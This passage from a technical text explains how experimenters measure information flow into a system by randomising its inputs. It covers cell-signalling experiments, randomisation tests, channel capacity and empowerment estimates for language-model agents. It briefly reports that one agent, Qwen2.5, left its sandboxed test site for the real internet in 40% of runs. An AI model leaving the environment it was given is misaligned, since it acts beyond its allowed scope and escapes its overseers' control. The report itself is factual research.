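Exact recovery is a demanding criterion. A decoder that gets each of 100 bits right 95% of the time, with independent errors, recovers the whole string in only 0.6% of trials. At that success rate, Fano's inequality guarantees a flow of only about half a bit. Scoring the bits separately bounds the remaining uncertainty at 100 × h₂(0.05), or 28.6 bits, so the flow is at least 71 bits. The experimenter should choose the scoring method before looking at the test data.

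### A living cell under random light

Biologists have measured flows into living cells in this way. Nałęcz-Jawecki, Gagliardi and colleagues (2023), in *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour*, engineered human breast cells to carry a growth-factor receptor that responds to blue light. They sent 0.1-second flashes at irregular times. A fluorescent protein showed the response of ERK, an enzyme further along the signalling pathway, and a classifier reconstructed the flashes from the fluorescence. The researchers calculated the input entropy from the design of the flash sequence and the information lost from the reconstruction errors.

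The result depended on how they chose the flashes.

| Input | Estimated flow in bits per hour |
|---|---|
| A flash or no flash, with equal probability, at regular times | 4.1 |
| Random intervals between flashes | 5.6 |
| Random intervals with a minimum gap | 6.6 |

Sending more information didn't always make the cells transmit more. With a slot every three minutes, the input carried 20 bits per hour, but the cells transmitted less information than with a slot every five minutes. They responded poorly to flashes in quick succession.

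These figures fall short of the guarantee in the example with 100-bit strings. Each averages the best two to four of the six to nine experiments with that type of input, which tends to make it too high. In the experiments with regular slots, the flashes followed one fixed sequence of 19 digits or its negation, so the input had far less entropy than it would have had with a fresh random sequence in every trial.

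Nałęcz-Jawecki, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared a noncancerous lung cell line with a lung cancer line in *Quantifying cancer- and drug-induced changes in Shannon information capacity of RTK signaling*. They trained a neural network to predict the light flashes and subtracted its log loss from an input rate of 16.4 bits per hour. The noncancerous cells transmitted 7.8 bits per hour and the cancer cells almost none. A drug that blocks the cancer-causing protein raised the cancer cells' rate to about 3 bits per hour. These averages exclude cells with too little or too much of the light-sensitive receptor, which transmitted markedly less.

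If the investigator assigns the receptor to the passive boundary, the light enters through the cell's senses, and the experiments measure perception rather than infiltration. To measure infiltration, an experimenter would have to randomise something that the receptors don't register.

### Exact tests of zero flow

An experimenter who knows the distribution of the inputs can also test exactly for zero flow, even when the variables are continuous. Katsevich and Ramdas (2020) point out in *The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test* that such tests require no assumptions about how the system responds to the inputs. *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (2025) notes that this distribution is often unavailable in practice, but randomising the inputs supplies it.

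The conditional randomisation test, which *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced, uses this knowledge directly. The experimenter chooses any statistic T that tends to be large when the inputs affect the next viscera, such as the score of a trained critic, and computes it on the real data. A computer then draws K new sets of inputs from the same distribution, leaves the rest of the data unchanged, and computes T for each set. The p-value is

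( 1 + number of redrawn sets with T at least as large as the real one ) / ( K + 1 )

If the boundary is sealed, the real inputs are no more related to the next viscera than the redrawn ones. They are one more draw from the same distribution, so their T is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 redrawn sets, the chance that the real one ranks first is at most one in a thousand. This holds for any sample size and any statistic. A poor critic makes the test less likely to find a leak but doesn't make false alarms more likely. Runge's local shuffle only approximates the distribution that the experimenter here knows exactly.

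Finding which of many environment cells leak takes more computation, because testing each cell separately requires very small p-values and therefore many redraws. In a simulation with 600 variables, the tests in *Panning for Gold* took about three years of computing time. The paper's alternative, knockoffs, took about six hours and was somewhat less sensitive. It gives every input variable a synthetic twin that has no effect on the outcome. If the experimenter drew the inputs independently, a second independent draw can serve as the twin.

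The method then scores how much each variable helps to predict the outcome and subtracts the score of that variable's twin. For a variable with no effect, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so we can estimate how many of the large positive differences are false from the number of large negative ones. If 40 cells have differences above some threshold and two have differences below minus that threshold, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 2)/40, or 7.5%.

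Random inputs help much less in showing that a boundary is intact. A better decoder might recover an input that the first one missed, and a leak may open too rarely to appear in the trials. The experiment also provides no information about parts of the environment that the experimenter didn't vary.

### Flow, arrow strength and capacity

An experimenter who can intervene also has to decide what to measure. One option is the flow under a chosen input distribution. Janzing and colleagues propose another, the strength of a causal arrow from one variable to a second. They imagine cutting the arrow and feeding the second variable independent draws from the first variable's overall distribution. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original distribution from the one after the cut.

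Their example is a vaccine that older people request more often but that works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from a person's choice to infection means giving out the same number of vaccinations at random. For the arrow from the environment e to the next viscera and active boundary x, with z again standing for the present viscera and boundary, the strength is the average of

ln [ p(x|z,e) / Σ p(e\*) p(x|z,e\*) ]

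where the sum runs over all environments e\*. The denominator is a decision rule in Critch's sense, because it predicts x without using the actual environment. The arrow's strength is therefore a description error, and it equals the infiltration plus the misfit of that decision rule. Janzing and colleagues prove the same decomposition in their own terms. The misfit vanishes when the environment is independent of z, so the two measures agree in an experiment that randomises the whole environment.

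*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that arrow strength doesn't distinguish information a variable generated from information it inherited. If the viscera send out a random number, erase every copy they hold and then read it back directly from the environment, both infiltration and the strength of the arrow from the environment to the viscera include the whole number.

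A third option is channel capacity, the largest flow that any input distribution could produce. The table compares the three measures, in nats, for viscera that read a coin in the environment directly at every step.

| The coin | Infiltration | Arrow strength | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, and P doesn't show it | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Heads 1% of the time, and P doesn't show it | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.693 |
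| Fair, and P shows a copy | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Heads 1% of the time, and P shows a copy | 0 | 0.056 | 0.693 |

Arrow strength shows a dependence that the passive boundary masks, but only capacity shows what a rarely used channel could carry.

If the transition probabilities are known and the number of inputs is finite, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the capacity. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) sets out the steps. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all inputs. It computes the divergence of each input's outcome distribution from the average outcome distribution. It then multiplies each input's probability by the exponential of that input's divergence, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats.

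Suppose the viscera always copy tails correctly but register heads only half the time. With a fair coin, the flow is 0.216 nats, and the divergences are 0.288 for tails and 0.144 for heads. The first pass lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.46. It converges to 0.4, where both divergences equal the capacity of 0.223 nats. At every stage, the capacity lies between the current flow and the largest divergence, so the iteration can stop once the gap between them is small enough.

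For a fixed z, no distribution of environments can produce a flow above the capacity. Averaging the capacity over the states z that occur therefore gives an upper bound on infiltration. Calculating this bound requires knowing the response to every possible input, and an environment of 1,000 binary cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data.

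Some research on agents uses capacity under the name "empowerment". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes an agent's empowerment as the greatest potential causal flow from its actuators to its sensors at a later time. This flow goes out through the active boundary and back through the passive one. Critch's definition permits this, so high empowerment is not a leak. *Empowerment* (2013) recommends computing empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm when noise makes the outcome of an action uncertain.

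Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed the capacity in 2026 for 50,000 small artificial situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. The mean was 0.585 bits. A person choosing the best action for a randomly assigned goal would transmit 0.497 bits about that goal, for which Fano's inequality gave a lower bound of 0.274 bits. Capacity can exceed the information transmitted about goals by much more. In another of their examples, a person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps, so the capacity is 9 bits. But the flow from goals to outcomes is zero, because none of the person's goals involves the switches.

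When the transition probabilities are unknown, empowerment is as hard to estimate as other flows. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much an agent's action reveals about a later state once the present state is known. They used the agent's own choice of actions rather than the distribution that maximises the flow. On a copy of Reddit, they estimated 0.71 bits for GPT-4o and 0.42 bits for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

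Their estimator subtracts one score trained with InfoNCE from another, so it isn't a lower bound. The average estimate for failed login attempts was negative, at −0.09 bits. The estimates for a third model, Qwen2.5, were high despite its poor results. In 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real internet, where it could reach more varied states. On small games, where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values by counting, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

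### Experiments that locate an agent

Interventions can also show which variables affect which, without measuring any flow. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to find agents, defined roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

The procedure starts with a leave-one-out test. To find out whether W directly affects X, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of X changes. If it does for at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow from W to X. To test a boundary, the experimenter fixes V, A and P and varies E. If changing E doesn't alter the distribution of (V′, A′) for any setting of V, A and P, the capacity is zero in every state, and the infiltration is zero under every distribution of histories.

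For agents, Kenton and colleagues also intervene on the mechanisms that connect the variables. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses to go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn of the change, the mouse changes its rule for choosing.

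Two further experiments distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get there. If the experimenter disconnects everything that the cheese affects, the rule still responds to the location of the cheese, so the cheese is a goal. If the experimenter disconnects the mouse's position from the cheese, the rule no longer responds to how slippery the ice is, so the position matters only as a means. The rule also stops responding to the cheese if the mouse's choice has no effect on its position, so the choice is a decision rather than a natural process that happens to follow the cheese.

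The results could help an investigator decide which variables to treat as a system's actions, but they don't locate the system's boundary. A thermostat may have a well-sealed case, but it wouldn't adapt if someone turned its heater into a cooler. Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if the heater had been a cooler.

The procedure also requires many comparisons of distributions. The leave-one-out test needs up to 48 with four binary variables and about 100 million with 20. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist but usually require stronger assumptions. Their proof that the procedure finds the right arrows assumes the exact distributions are known, but an experimenter has to estimate each one from repeated trials. A change to a mechanism must also last for many trials so that the system can learn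 about it. They expect the method to be most practical in software, where experiments are easy to run.

### What interventions cost

The flow under random inputs may differ greatly from the flow in the system's normal life, as it did for the cell with the salt pump. The natural flow describes how the cell usually works, and the experimental flow indicates what a sudden change in its surroundings could do. An experimenter who has learned how the viscera respond to each input could in principle calculate the natural flow, but would also need to know how likely each environment is given V, A and P, which is seldom possible for a large system.

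The experimenter usually picks a distribution that the equipment can produce and the system can tolerate. Nałęcz-Jawecki and colleagues wrote of their 2023 experiments that flashes in regular slots seem "rather artificial" for a cell. They chose the distribution for the 2025 experiments partly to get as much information through as possible. An earlier version of *Quantifying cancer- and drug-induced changes in Shannon information capacity of RTK signaling* estimated by simulation that the best distribution would carry 5 to 15% more information. The input must also reach only the environment. A lamp that lights the water but also warms the viscera creates a path into the system that may not otherwise exist.

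An experimenter can't return some systems, such as a country, to an earlier state and try a different input. Confidence intervals for independent trials don't apply to such a system, because each trial may change how it responds to the next. But if the experimenter draws each input independently of everything that has already happened, a version of Hoeffding's inequality still limits the error. If 950 of 1,000 successive trials succeed, we can say with 99% confidence that the average chance of success over those trials was at least 90.2%. By Fano's inequality, the average flow was then at least about 90 bits per trial. These bounds cover only those 1,000 trials, since the system may respond differently afterwards.
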